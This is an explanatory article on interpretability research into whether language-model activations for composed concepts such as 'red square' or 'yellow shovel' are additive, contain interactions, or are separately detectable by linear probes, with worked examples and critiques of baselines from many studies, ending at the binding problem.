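# Whether Composed Concepts Have Predictable, Separately Detectable Representations in Language Models

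## The question and the three claims it contains

A composed concept combines other concepts. "Yellow shovel" combines "yellow" with "shovel", "red square" combines a colour with a shape, and "walk, used as a verb" combines a word with a part of speech. A language model, the type of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, constantly has to handle such combinations, including many that were rare in its training text. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of neural networks, have yet to settle whether a model's internal state for a composed concept follows from its states for the parts, whether it contains anything more, and whether an observer could detect the combination itself.

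The problem is interesting because combinations can far outnumber the concepts that form them. A hundred adjectives and a thousand nouns are 1,100 concepts, but they make 100,000 pairs. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) uses coloured shapes to describe two ways a network could represent combinations. It could devote one neuron to each pair of colour and shape. The representations of a red circle and a red square would then have nothing in common, and anyone studying the network would have to learn each combination separately. Or it could have separate neurons for colours and shapes and activate one of each, so that anyone who understood the colours and the shapes would understand every coloured shape.

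A *primitive concept* is whatever a given experiment treats as a part. For example, "red" is primitive in an experiment on red squares, though it may itself have parts.

### Activations and the tools for reading them

A language model splits its input into words or pieces of words and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each word position, called the *activation* at that layer and position. In LLaMA-2-13B, which Meta released in 2023, each activation has 5,120 numbers. These give a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions, just as two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper. The examples below use two dimensions where possible.

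A *concept vector* is a direction in this space that stands for a concept. Researchers usually compute one by averaging the activations on many texts about, say, dogs, and subtracting the average over other texts. The subtraction removes what the two sets of texts share, leaving a vector that points from "not about dogs" towards "about dogs".

A *linear probe* is a classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the products to get a total called the *readout*, and compares the readout with a threshold. The threshold corresponds to a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more, with all the yes answers on one side. Researchers can also compute a readout by using the entries of a concept vector as the weights.

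Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a concept vector describes a movement (how the activation shifts when the concept appears), while a probe describes a measurement. The two transform differently when the activations are re-expressed in new coordinates, and they can point in different directions. Suppose "cat" adds (1,0) to the activation and "happy" adds (1,1). A probe with weights (1,0) gives 1 for both vectors, so it can't tell them apart. A probe with weights (1,−1) gives 1 for the cat vector and 0 for the happy one, although it points 45 degrees away from the cat vector. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate a similar case and state the general condition that the probe for one feature has to lie roughly at right angles to the vectors of the *other* features, whatever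 angles those vectors make among themselves.

A probe can also score well by memorising labels, such as which words are nouns. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard control for this. A second probe is trained on the same activations with a random label for each word, and only the margin by which the real probe beats it counts. Even then, a good score establishes only that the activations contain the information, not that the model relies on it when predicting the next word.

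With a *sparse autoencoder*, researchers don't have to name the concept in advance. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a *latent*, active on some inputs and inactive on the rest, and researchers work out what it stands for from the texts that activate it. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) cites growing evidence that these dictionaries often do worse than simpler linear methods. The dictionaries are also incomplete. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes one with 13 million latents that had entries for only some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, though the model could answer questions about the city's street corners. Failing to find a latent for "yellow shovel" is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept.

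*Steering* means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs, to change what it writes. In a well-known demonstration, Anthropic's researchers increased the activation of a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and its answers shifted towards the topic of the bridge. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists this demonstration among the early evidence in the field.

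### The linear representation hypothesis

Much of this work rests on one idea about how a model stores several concepts at once. The *linear representation hypothesis*, in its additive form, is the claim that an activation is the sum of the vectors of the concepts present:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here h is the activation and each c is one concept's vector, which stays the same whatever other concepts are present. Zhang and McCoy (2026) state the hypothesis in this form in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, and McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) give a numerical example in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. If "dogs" has the vector (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" has (0.6, 1.8), then "dogs jump" has (2.6, 1.5). A slightly richer version multiplies each vector by a number for how strongly the concept is present. Anthropic's 2024 note calls the two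 properties that make such a scheme linear "Composition as Addition" and "Intensity as Scaling", and the question here concerns the first.

The linear representation hypothesis goes back to word vectors of the early 2010s, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector near "queen". The name spread much later, and Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using it in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They found that a large share of the literature assumes the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify probes, steering or sparse autoencoders. They also distinguish a strong version, on which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, on which some are. The weak version is close to unfalsifiable. The strong version is false, since several models, for instance, lay out the days of the week in a circle, which does not fit on a single direction.

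Neither verdict settles the question of composition. The circular representation of weekdays is evidence against the idea that each feature occupies exactly one direction, but additivity concerns how features combine when several occur together. Vectors on a circle can be added to other vectors just as vectors on a line can. Anthropic's note makes this point and treats additivity as the more fundamental of the two ideas.

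Additive storage also does not guarantee that a linear probe can read the result. A sum can hold many more concepts than the activation has numbers, provided that the concept vectors overlap only slightly and few concepts occur at once. Researchers call this superposition. Garg and colleagues calculated how many numbers an activation needs for its features to be recoverable. If a model stores m features, at most k of which are present in any one text, a suitable non-linear procedure can recover them all from about k·log(m/k) numbers. Linear probes need a quantity that grows nearly with the square of k; k²·log m numbers are enough, and the proven minimum is smaller only by minor factors. Even if a model adds its concepts perfectly, its activations could therefore have too few numbers for linear probes to recover them.

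The best argument for expecting concepts to combine by addition comes from vision. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked what an image model must look like for a linear readout trained on only some combinations of concepts to work on all of them. For concepts with two values each, and under a standard training method, they prove that the activation must be a sum of one vector per concept, with the directions for different concepts at right angles. The proof also assumes that retraining the readout on a different set of examples leaves its probabilities exactly the same, a strong condition that they call an idealisation. In real image models they found the additive structure only in part, though models with more of it did better on unseen combinations. These results are a reason to look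 for additivity in language models, but not evidence that they have it.

One reason to doubt it is also that addition ignores order, so a plain sum gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same activation. A model could avoid this by using separate vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but McCoy and colleagues think this is unlikely because it would need an independent vector for every word in every position. Plain addition therefore doesn't solve the problem of *binding*, which is how to represent who does what to whom, or which property belongs to which object.

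### Three claims that need different evidence

Someone who says that a model "represents yellow shovels" may mean that the activation for yellow shovels is predictable from the activations for yellow and for shovels, that it contains something those activations do not account for, or that one can detect yellow shovels specifically, not just yellow things and shovels. People often shift between these claims.

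Testing *predictability* requires a held-out combination, which has known parts but was not used to fit the rule. For example, one can fit the rule on red squares, red circles and blue squares, then test it on blue circles. The score also needs a baseline. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), the ingredients of a mathematical concept explained about a fifth of its vector, while random concepts explained 12 to 17 per cent. The rule need not be addition. McCoy and colleagues approximate activations by multiplying a vector for each word by a vector for its position and summing the products. They fitted this formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked on sentences in which "scientist" was the subject.

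*Interaction* is the reliable difference between the activation for a combination and its *additive prediction*, the activation one would expect if each part contributed the same vector in every combination. The difference has to be reliable because averages over a finite number of texts always vary a little, and this noise contributes to whatever the prediction misses. To separate interaction from noise, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, divide the occurrences of each combination into two halves and measure the leftover difference in each. A real difference points the same way in both halves. If there is only noise, the two estimates have no consistent direction in common, so their product averages out to zero. On artificial data with no interaction, the method raised a false alarm about one time in twenty, as it should.

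A reliable leftover may still have little effect on the model's output. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, studied prompts that combine a persona with a task, such as "As Warren Buffett, give advice". Xu replaced the model's activation at the end of the prompt with the additive prediction and measured how far the model's predictions for the next ten words moved, on a scale where zero means no change. In Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, the median shift was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.033 at layer 10 and 1.371 at layer 18. At layers 6 and 10, the leftover could be large and still barely change the output, so the size of an interaction and its effect need to be measured separately.

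*Separate detectability* requires evidence of a yellow shovel in an individual text that detectors for "yellow" and "shovel", used together, could not supply. The cases that test this are texts where both parts are present but the combination is absent, such as a description of a yellow bucket beside a red shovel. The evidence has to come from individual texts because an interaction that is clear in the average of a hundred sentences may be far too small to identify a yellow shovel in any one of them.

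These claims can hold in different combinations. McCoy and colleagues' formula is predictable but not additive, so a model that followed it would show both predictability and interaction. A model that added perfectly would show no interaction, but a linear probe could still pick out the combination, as the last part of this section shows.

### Splitting an activation into parts and remainder

To measure an interaction one needs a definite additive prediction. Houghton and colleagues start from a grid with items along one side and classes along the other. For them the items are words and the classes are grammatical categories. Each cell M(i,c) holds the mean activation for item i in class c, and they write it as

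M(i,c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i,c)

The grand mean μ is the average of the whole grid. The item effect α(i) is the average for that item across all classes, minus μ. The class effect β(c) is the average for that class across all items, minus μ. The interaction γ(i,c) is what remains. (For English words that serve as both noun and verb, they found that the remainder is really there.)

A grid of four invented means shows how it works. Let red cubes have the mean activation (4,4), red balls (4,0), blue cubes (0,2) and blue balls (0,0). The grand mean is (2,1.5). The two red cells average (4,2), so the effect of "red" is (2,0.5). The two cube cells average (2,3), so the effect of "cube" is (0,1.5). Adding the three gives (4,3.5) as the prediction for a red cube. The measured mean is (4,4), which leaves an interaction of (0,0.5). The other cells work the same way:

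| Combination | Measured mean | Additive prediction | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cube | (4, 4) | (4, 3.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| red ball | (4, 0) | (4, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| blue cube | (0, 2) | (0, 2.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| blue ball | (0, 0) | (0, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) |

The first coordinate is additive because going from blue to red adds 4 whatever the shape. The interaction is entirely in the second coordinate, where going from ball to cube adds 4 for a red object but only 2 for a blue one.

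The red cube can also be predicted in the same way as in the king and queen analogy. Adding the blue cube to the red ball and subtracting the blue ball gives (4,0) + (0,2) − (0,0) = (4,2). The remainder is now (0,2), four times as long as before, although the four means are the same. Xu's persona experiments use this kind of remainder, with a neutral prompt in place of the blue ball.

The factor of four holds in every two-by-two grid. The averages in the first method include the red cube itself, so three quarters of whatever is peculiar to the red cube is absorbed into the prediction through the grand mean, the effect of "red" and the effect of "cube". Only the analogy predicts the red cube from the other three cells alone. It makes the interaction look four times larger, but it also multiplies the measurement noise by four, so the evidence for an interaction is no stronger.

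The usual way of building concept vectors can even reduce the remainder to zero. The vector for "red" is the mean of the red cells minus the mean of the blue ones, (4,2) − (0,1) = (4,1). The vector for "cube" is likewise (2,3) − (2,0) = (0,3). Adding both to the blue ball at (0,0) gives (4,4), which is the red cube. This also holds in every two-by-two grid, however strong the interaction, because each concept vector includes half of the discrepancy. A study that built its vectors this way and reported that they add up to the combination would be reporting a result that arithmetic guarantees. So a statement that "ten per cent is left over" means little unless the reader knows which prediction it is left over from, and whether the combination was used to make that prediction.

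### "Both" and "exactly one"

Suppose addition holds perfectly in a model. Being red adds 1 to the first coordinate and being square adds 1 to the second, so red squares are at (1,1), other red things at (1,0), other squares at (0,1) and everything else at (0,0). There is no interaction between the two concepts, and the model has only a direction for "red" and a direction for "square".

A linear probe for "red and square" nevertheless works without error. It adds the two coordinates and outputs yes if the total exceeds 1.5, which is true only of the red square, whose total is 2. This works because a straight line separates the corner (1,1) from the other three.

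No line can separate things that are red or square, but not both, from everything else. Logicians call this combination exclusive or, or XOR. Suppose a probe adds a weight a for red, a weight b for square and a constant d, and a positive total means yes. It would need a + d > 0 for a thing that is only red and b + d > 0 for one that is only square, so a + b + 2d > 0. It would also need d < 0 for a thing that is neither and a + b + d < 0 for a red square, so a + b + 2d < 0. These two requirements contradict each other.

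This makes XOR a much more informative thing to probe for than "both". If the four means are perfectly additive, no linear probe can get all four right, so a probe that succeeds has found a departure from addition. But the departure can be tiny. Give the model a third coordinate that is zero except for red squares, where it is 0.1. The total x + y − 20z − 0.5 is then 0.5 for the two "exactly one" cases and −0.5 for the other two, which is perfect separation. The cost is a weight of 20 on the third coordinate, against weights of 1 on the others. (The departure also has to lead out of the plane of the two part directions. The cubes and balls above have an interaction within the plane, and no line separates XOR for them.)

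Something like this seems to happen in real models. Probes can read the XOR of unrelated features from LLaMA-2-13B. In the online discussion of this finding, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one participant argued that it does not require a dedicated XOR computation. If the same network components help to write two features, each feature will be represented slightly differently when the other is present, and a small but systematic difference is enough for a probe to detect the XOR. This incidental interaction seems a likelier explanation than dedicated storage of XORs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports a matching pattern in a small artificial network, where the largest weight needed to read an XOR was 40/3, compared with 4 for one of the plain features.

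The baseline for this test should be about 75 per cent accuracy rather than chance. A purely additive model permits a probe for "at least one", which agrees with "exactly one" (XOR) in three cases out of four. One participant in the same discussion, working with a different model, read each of two features with over 90 per cent accuracy but their XOR with at most 75 per cent, which is no evidence of an interaction.

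A successful linear probe for "red and square" therefore does not prove that the model has a dedicated representation of the combination. The probe would also succeed on a model that only adds the two concepts together. On that model, if the activation summarized the whole scene, the probe would also give a positive result for a red circle beside a blue square. At a minimum, the probe should outperform a detector built only from the separate readouts for "red" and "square", on texts that were not used to fit either one. The probe should not be scored against its own outputs, since that would assume what the test is meant to establish.

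A successful probe can be just as misleading about the parts of a composed concept. In Olah's network with one neuron for each coloured shape, nothing stands for red, but a linear probe for "red" works perfectly by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and red triangles.

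## Predicting a phrase from its words

The most direct test of predictability is to compute a vector for a phrase from the vectors of its words, then compare it with the vector the model actually produces. An early example of composing word vectors comes from word2vec, a program released in 2013. It gives every word one vector, a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. In its best-known result, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". If the subtraction leaves something like "royal", then the addition composes "royal" with "woman".

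The result is weaker than it looks, because most programs exclude the three input words from the possible answers. The sum never exactly matches a word's vector, so the program returns the word whose vector has the highest *cosine similarity* to the sum. Cosine similarity compares directions. It is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed the input words as answers and ran a standard set of about 19,500 analogies. The nearest word was then the starting word (here "king") in 93 per cent of cases and the word added to it (here "woman") in 5 per cent. The vectors for "man" and "woman" are close together, so subtracting one and adding the other changes "king" very little.

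With the input words excluded, the method solved 60 per cent of the problems. Returning the nearest neighbour of "king" and ignoring "man" and "woman" would have solved about 24 per cent. For plurals, this shortcut solved 70 per cent, because "bananas" is already a close neighbour of "banana", and moving in the direction opposite to the offset solved 45 per cent. If the offsets are consistent, reversing the question should make no difference, but accuracy on well-known capitals fell from 90 per cent to 53 per cent.

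Another objection is that proponents pick favourable examples. The accuracy Linzen measured ranged from 13 to 90 per cent depending on the type of relation, and *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) also found that the method captures some relations better than others. The method's margin over the shortcuts shows that some consistent offsets exist, but the "queen" example makes it look more reliable than it is across relations.

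### Rules for combining two vectors

Let u and v be the vectors of the first and second word, and p the vector of the phrase. The simplest rule is addition, p = u + v. It ignores word order, so "arms control" and "control arms" get the same vector, although the data in Yu and Ettinger's *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers* (2020) give the two phrases a similarity of only 0.473. Addition also ignores which word is the *head*, the word that names the kind of thing the phrase refers to. In English the head is usually the last word, as in "bookstore", which is a kind of store. Weighted addition, p = αu + βv, can give one position more weight than the other, but the weights are the same for every phrase.

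Elementwise multiplication, pᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, multiplies the first number of u by the first number of v, and so on. It too ignores word order and does not distinguish the head from the other word. It is meant to keep what both words have in common, which makes sense if each number measures an amount of something. But activations also contain negative numbers. If both words and their phrase have the vector (−0.5, 0.5), multiplication predicts (0.25, 0.25), which is at right angles to the correct answer.

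Dilation treats the second word as the head and stretches it in the direction of the first:

p = (u·u)v + (λ − 1)(u·v)u

Here u·v is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers, and λ is the stretching factor. With λ = 1, the phrase vector points in the same direction as the second word's vector. A larger λ strengthens whatever the second word shares with the first. If all word vectors are equally long and every pair overlaps to about the same degree, dilation amounts to weighted addition.

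The most flexible of these rules is a fitted linear map, p = Au + Bv + b. A and B are matrices, which can rotate a vector, stretch it or delete parts of it, and b is a constant vector. Because A always acts on the first word and B on the second, the rule can account for both word order and which word is the head. For example, it could keep everything about "ball" and only the colour of "red". It is still additive in the sense of the previous section, because "red" contributes the same vector Au whatever noun follows it. For vectors of 768 numbers, the two matrices have nearly 1.2 million entries, so a good score means little unless it comes from phrases that weren't used to fit the map.

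### How well the rules fit

In an early large test, *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, Liu and Neubig (2022) took 823,000 phrases from a collection of grammatically analysed English, split each in two, and predicted the representation of the whole phrase from those of its two parts. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, language models from 2018 to 2021. In most cases the best rule was a weighted sum of the parts' representations plus a constant. In BERT, for instance, the predicted representation of "green eggs and ham" was 12 times that of "green eggs" plus 20 times that of "and ham" plus the constant.

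Cosine similarities were very high even without composition. In one version of RoBERTa, plain addition scored 0.9994 and the left half alone scored 0.9985. The scores were this close to 1 because activations in many models lie in a narrow cone, so any two of them point in nearly the same direction. Liu and Neubig corrected for this by dividing the prediction's distance from the correct phrase by its distance from a random one. Lower scores are better on this measure, and 1 is no better than chance. When they represented each phrase by the average over its words, addition scored 0.39 in BERT, the right half alone 0.22 and the best rule 0.21. The right half alone also beat addition in the other three models. Many of the right halves are much longer than the left ones (one phrase, for example, splits into "he" and everything he said), so the right half probably does well because it contains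 most of the words.

Newer models do better at plain addition. Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, tested 8,956 English compounds such as "bookstore" and "toothache" on commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for use in search. They compared the predicted vector for each compound with the real one and obtained these mean cosines:

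| Rule | Google | Mistral | OpenAI | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.852 | 0.854 | 0.609 | 0.891 |
| Weighted addition | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.609 | 0.891 |
| Multiplication | −0.038 | −0.042 | 0.001 | −0.610 |
| Dilation | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.607 | 0.891 |
| Fitted linear map | 0.922 | 0.914 | 0.767 | 0.932 |
| Small neural network | 0.865 | 0.854 | 0.673 | 0.932 |

Nagar and colleagues fitted the linear map by ridge regression, which penalises large entries in the matrices. The map came first or equal first in every case, though addition reached on average 89 per cent of the map's cosine in the three newer models. Some of the map's lead may come from being scored on the same compounds it was fitted to, because they describe a split into training and test compounds only for the neural network. Nagar and colleagues also compared each set of scores with the cosines between random pairs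 of compounds, such as "hamstring" and "turtleneck". BERT has the highest cosines for addition, but its result is the least impressive of the four because its scores largely overlap with those of the random pairs. In the newer models they hardly overlap.

Random pairs are still a weak baseline, since "store" alone would probably resemble "bookstore" more than "hamstring" resembles "turtleneck". A second experiment, on phrases made of a colour and a noun, used the individual words as a better baseline. The sum of "red" and "ball" was closer to "red ball" than either word was. In the Google and Mistral models, it was nearly as close as the paraphrase "red-colored ball".

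### Composition or shared words

Adding the vectors of the two component words also approximated the vectors of 10,000 invented compounds such as "zoodough". The mean cosine in Mistral's model was 0.862, slightly higher than for real compounds. Nagar and colleagues conclude that compositionality comes from the architecture of these models and not from their training. A simpler explanation is that a model that splits "zoodough" into "zoo" and "dough" and blends their vectors would produce something near the sum, whether or not it represented a meaning for the whole compound.

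Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, provide data that help separate these explanations. They used 2,458 sentences from conversations with a booking assistant, labelled with 90 different combinations of concepts such as "location", "theatre name" and "genre". For each combination, they fitted one vector per concept to the other 89, added the vectors for the concepts in the held-out combination, and compared the sum with that combination's true average. As a baseline, they repeated the procedure with 100 random shuffles of the labels.

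| Model | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled labels | Correct combination among five nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT (small sentence model) | 0.776 | 0.487 | 59% |
| OpenAI embedding model | 0.775 | 0.494 | 57% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.936 | 0.815 | 52% |

With shuffled labels, the correct combination was among the five nearest only 4 to 5 per cent of the time, so the additive prediction carries information about unseen combinations. Llama has the highest cosine but the smallest margin over its baseline.

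Guo and colleagues report that additivity in SBERT grows through the layers and then drops at the last one, where the cosine falls from 0.94 to 0.78. The shuffled baseline falls further, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the margin over the baseline rises from 0.11 to 0.29. The share of combinations found among the five nearest vectors falls only from 62 to 59 per cent. The drop in cosine therefore seems to come mostly from the vectors no longer pointing in such similar directions.

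They also tested copies of BERT saved at different stages of training, including one with random weights. The untrained copy's cosine was 0.9884, against 0.9882 for shuffled labels, which suggests no additivity. Yet the correct combination was among the five nearest 44 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent after 20,000 training steps and 48 per cent after two million. An untrained network has learned nothing about theatres or genres, so it can only pass on surface features of the text, and sentences about the same concepts tend to share words. Nagar and colleagues may therefore be right that architecture produces much of the additivity, but this kind of additivity has little to do with meaning.

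Yu and Ettinger had already tested older models for this by choosing pairs of two-word phrases so that the number of words they shared no longer revealed how similar their meanings were. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers* (2021) summarises the outcome as a significant drop in performance, which suggests that those models represented little about a phrase beyond the words in it. The newer embedding models have yet to face an equally strict control in the studies above. (Baselines that use only word statistics matter again for mathematical definitions, which a later section covers.)

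### A question and its component questions

Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, apply addition to whole questions about wards (small electoral districts) in English cities. A composite question asks, for example, whether one ward is both far from another and west of it. Its component questions ask about distance and direction separately. At each layer of eight models with up to 8 billion parameters, they added the activations for the component questions and computed the cosine between this sum and the activation for the composite question. The cosines were high in Llama and the Qwen models, lower and more variable in the Mistral models, and higher for two components than for three. Radouane and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a compositional structure.

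They give no figure for unrelated questions, and that figure could be high. Suppose that any two questions in the set, related or not, have a cosine of c, and that all the activations are equally long. The cosine between one question and the sum of two others is then

c × √(2/(1 + c))

If c = 0.9, the cosine is 0.92 even without any composition. A c of around 0.9 is quite possible here. Guo and colleagues' shuffled baseline for Llama was already 0.82 on varied sentences, whereas these questions all follow a few templates, and the components name the same two wards as the composite question. A fair baseline would use the summed vectors of questions about the same wards with the wrong relations, such as "close to" and "east of". The comparison would then show how much lower the cosine is when the relations are wrong.

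Another test in the same study is more informative. Radouane and colleagues trained a probe to answer the questions from the activations, then measured whether its confidence on the sum of the components correlated with its confidence on the composite question. For yes-or-no questions, the correlation was 0.58 to 0.80 in Llama and the Qwen models, and 0.05 to 0.23 in the Mistral models. A direction common to all questions can't produce such a correlation, though shared wording might.

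The contrast between model families is somewhat doubtful. Another probe only had to identify which types of relation a question mentioned, which is clear from the question's wording. It was right more than 99.9 per cent of the time in Llama and Qwen but only 53 to 58 per cent of the time in Mistral. A working language model's activations should encode whether a question contains "north" or "close", so the researchers may have extracted Mistral's activations incorrectly.

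### Where in the network words combine

Everything so far depends on whether the model read the two words separately or together when it produced u and v. If it read them together, each vector may already carry information about the other word. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the two cases for the pieces of a single word. In the Llama models, the sum of the pieces resembled the whole word only if the model had processed the pieces together. A good fit for pieces read together shows that the model has spread the combined meaning over them, but not that the meaning is predictable from the pieces read separately.

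Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, looked for the layer where the combination happens. They ran a model up to a chosen layer, merged the activations of all the pieces of a word (or all the words of a phrase) into one vector, and continued the run with the shortened sequence. If the model already represents the word or phrase as a unit at that layer, merging should hurt performance only slightly. The main task was to name a word from its definition, and they used only definitions for which the model had given the right word without merging.

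Merging the pieces of each word by averaging reduced Llama3-8B's accuracy by 25 percentage points when done in the first layers, 6 points a quarter of the way up, 3 points at three quarters and 2 at the end. Keeping only the last piece reduced accuracy by almost 100, 95, 60 and 8 points at the same depths, so the last piece can't substitute for the whole word until very late in the network, if at all. Merging whole phrases also reduced accuracy considerably in the Llama models and in Google's Gemma-2B. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that composition is spread over the depth of the network rather than happening in one place.

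They also tested whether merging random groups of pieces lowered accuracy as much as merging the pieces of real words. In a version of Llama3-3B with extra training on the task, accuracy after merging a quarter of the way through the layers was 69 per cent for real words and 39 per cent for random groups. At three quarters the figures were 85 and 77 per cent, so word boundaries matter at both depths, but more at the earlier one.

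The recovery in later layers is harder to interpret. These models predict the next word from the activation at the last position of the text. By the late layers, much of the information needed for that prediction may already have moved there, in which case merging the earlier positions is harmless whatever they contain. The small gap between real words and random groups three quarters of the way through the model is consistent with this explanation. The experiment is good evidence that early layers have not yet formed stable units, but weaker evidence that later layers have formed them.

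### Idioms and opaque compounds

Idioms help distinguish composition from shared words because they contain the words without the usual meaning, as "ladybird" does with "bird" and "hot dog" with "dog". *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) tests this in model behaviour by checking whether a model accepts that a "red ball" is a ball but rejects the same inference for a compound that merely contains the noun. The corresponding test for vectors is whether adding the word vectors approximates the vector for "bookstore" better than the one for "hotdog". If the approximation is equally good for both, it reflects shared words rather than composition.

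The fit is slightly better for transparent compounds, whose meanings are easier to guess from their parts. Nagar and colleagues correlated each compound's fit with human ratings of its transparency. The correlations were 0.28 for Google's model, 0.23 for OpenAI's and 0.22 for Mistral's, so the ratings account for 5 to 8 per cent of the variation in fit. For BERT, the correlation was slightly negative.

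Liu and Neubig tested whether their best rule fitted idioms worse than ordinary phrases, as it should. They paired idioms with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency, such as "devil's advocate" with "baker's town". In the best case, the rule fitted the idiom worse in only 60 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. RoBERTa's representation of "noble gas" was also closer to that of "noble" than to that of "gas".

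Most of the fit in these studies therefore seems to come from the words themselves, so a high cosine for addition is poor evidence that a model has composed their meanings. A good fit for an idiom also doesn't mean that the model misinterprets it. The idiomatic meaning may be a small part of the vector, or the model may compute it only in context. In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) found signs of such contextual processing. Certain attention heads, the components that move information between word positions, were active across many different idioms, and the words of an idiom attended to each other more strongly because of processing in earlier layers. Adding the vectors of words processed separately would miss the effects of that attention.

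## Coloured shapes, and the problem of which property belongs to which object

Ordinary text rarely contains every combination of a set of concepts, but researchers can generate every combination of a few colours and shapes. Much of this work uses CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two networks, one for pictures and one for captions, and each turns its input into a single vector called an embedding. Training makes the embeddings of a picture and its caption point in similar directions. Newer experiments often use vision-language models, which are language models that also accept pictures. These models divide a picture into small patches and process an activation for each patch alongside the activations for the words.

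### One coloured object

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, approximated CLIP's caption embeddings by sums. Take the six captions that combine "a blue", "a red" or "a green" with "bike" or "house", and let u₀ be the average of their embeddings. The *ideal word* for "green" is the average of the two green captions minus u₀, and the one for "house" is the average of the three house captions minus u₀. The prediction for "a green house" is

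u₀ + u(green) + u(house)

This is the same split into a grand mean and two effects as in the first section. Trager and colleagues prove that no other additive scheme comes closer to the six embeddings overall. An ideal word measures how the word shifts the embedding on average across the chosen captions, so it depends on those captions and is not the same as the embedding of the word by itself. "Green house", for example, also suggests a greenhouse, which distorts the average for "green" unless that caption gets less weight.

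They also worked out what exact additivity would mean for CLIP's predictions. CLIP scores how well a caption fits a picture by taking the dot product of their embeddings, and this score acts as the logarithm of a probability. Adding vectors therefore multiplies probabilities. The caption embeddings are exactly additive if and only if colour and object are *conditionally independent* given the picture (assuming that the picture embeddings cover all dimensions of the space). For example, if a blurry picture shows something red with probability 0.8 and a house with probability 0.9, independence requires "a red house" to have probability 0.72. Independence is often a reasonable assumption for a single object.

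In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) asked whether it matters how researchers find the concept vectors. They used images of computer-generated solids in three colours and three shapes from the CLEVR dataset, bird photographs labelled by colour and size, and true and false statements on three topics. To detect red spheres, for example, they scored each image by its cosine similarity to the vectors for "red" and "sphere", then trained a linear model to predict "red sphere" from the two scores. The table gives the average precision, which is 1 if every red sphere ranks above everything else.

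| Source of the concept vectors | Solids | Birds | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of labelled examples | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| Compositional concept extraction | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| Random baseline | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

(The paper's text gives 0.971 instead of 1.000 for the labelled means on solids.) Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the data vary most, without using labels. Stein and colleagues conclude that such unsupervised methods find vectors that compose badly. The results clearly support this for birds and statements, but on the solids principal component analysis did almost as well as the labelled means. Their own method, compositional concept extraction, repeatedly looks for a subspace in which the data form clear clusters, takes the cluster centres as concepts, and removes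 that subspace before searching again. It scored perfectly on the solids and no better than the best older methods on the other datasets.

Stein and colleagues also argue that composable vectors must have two properties. Concepts from different attributes, such as "red" and "sphere", should be roughly at right angles, while concepts from the same attribute, such as "red" and "blue", should not be. Their proof assumes that the vectors of the combinations are random, which weakens the result. If each of the nine coloured solids had its own independent random vector, then after subtracting the grand mean, the colour averages would still be nearly at right angles to the shape averages. Any two colours would have a cosine of about −0.5, because three vectors that sum to zero can't all be at right angles to each other. A network that doesn't compose concepts can therefore have both properties.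 The 2026 proof by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, described in the first section, gives a better reason to expect right angles, because it assumes a readout that has to work on unseen combinations.

### Two objects and the binding problem

Suppose that a model represents a picture of two objects by adding the vectors for their colours and shapes. Let red be (1,0), blue (0,1), square (2,0) and triangle (0,2). A red square is then (3,0) and a blue triangle (0,3), so the scene is (3,3). A blue square is (2,1) and a red triangle (1,2), which also add up to (3,3). Both sums contain the same four vectors, so they would be equal whatever vectors we chose. The binding problem is how to represent which colour belongs to which shape. People face it too, and sometimes report a red circle after briefly seeing a red square and a green circle.

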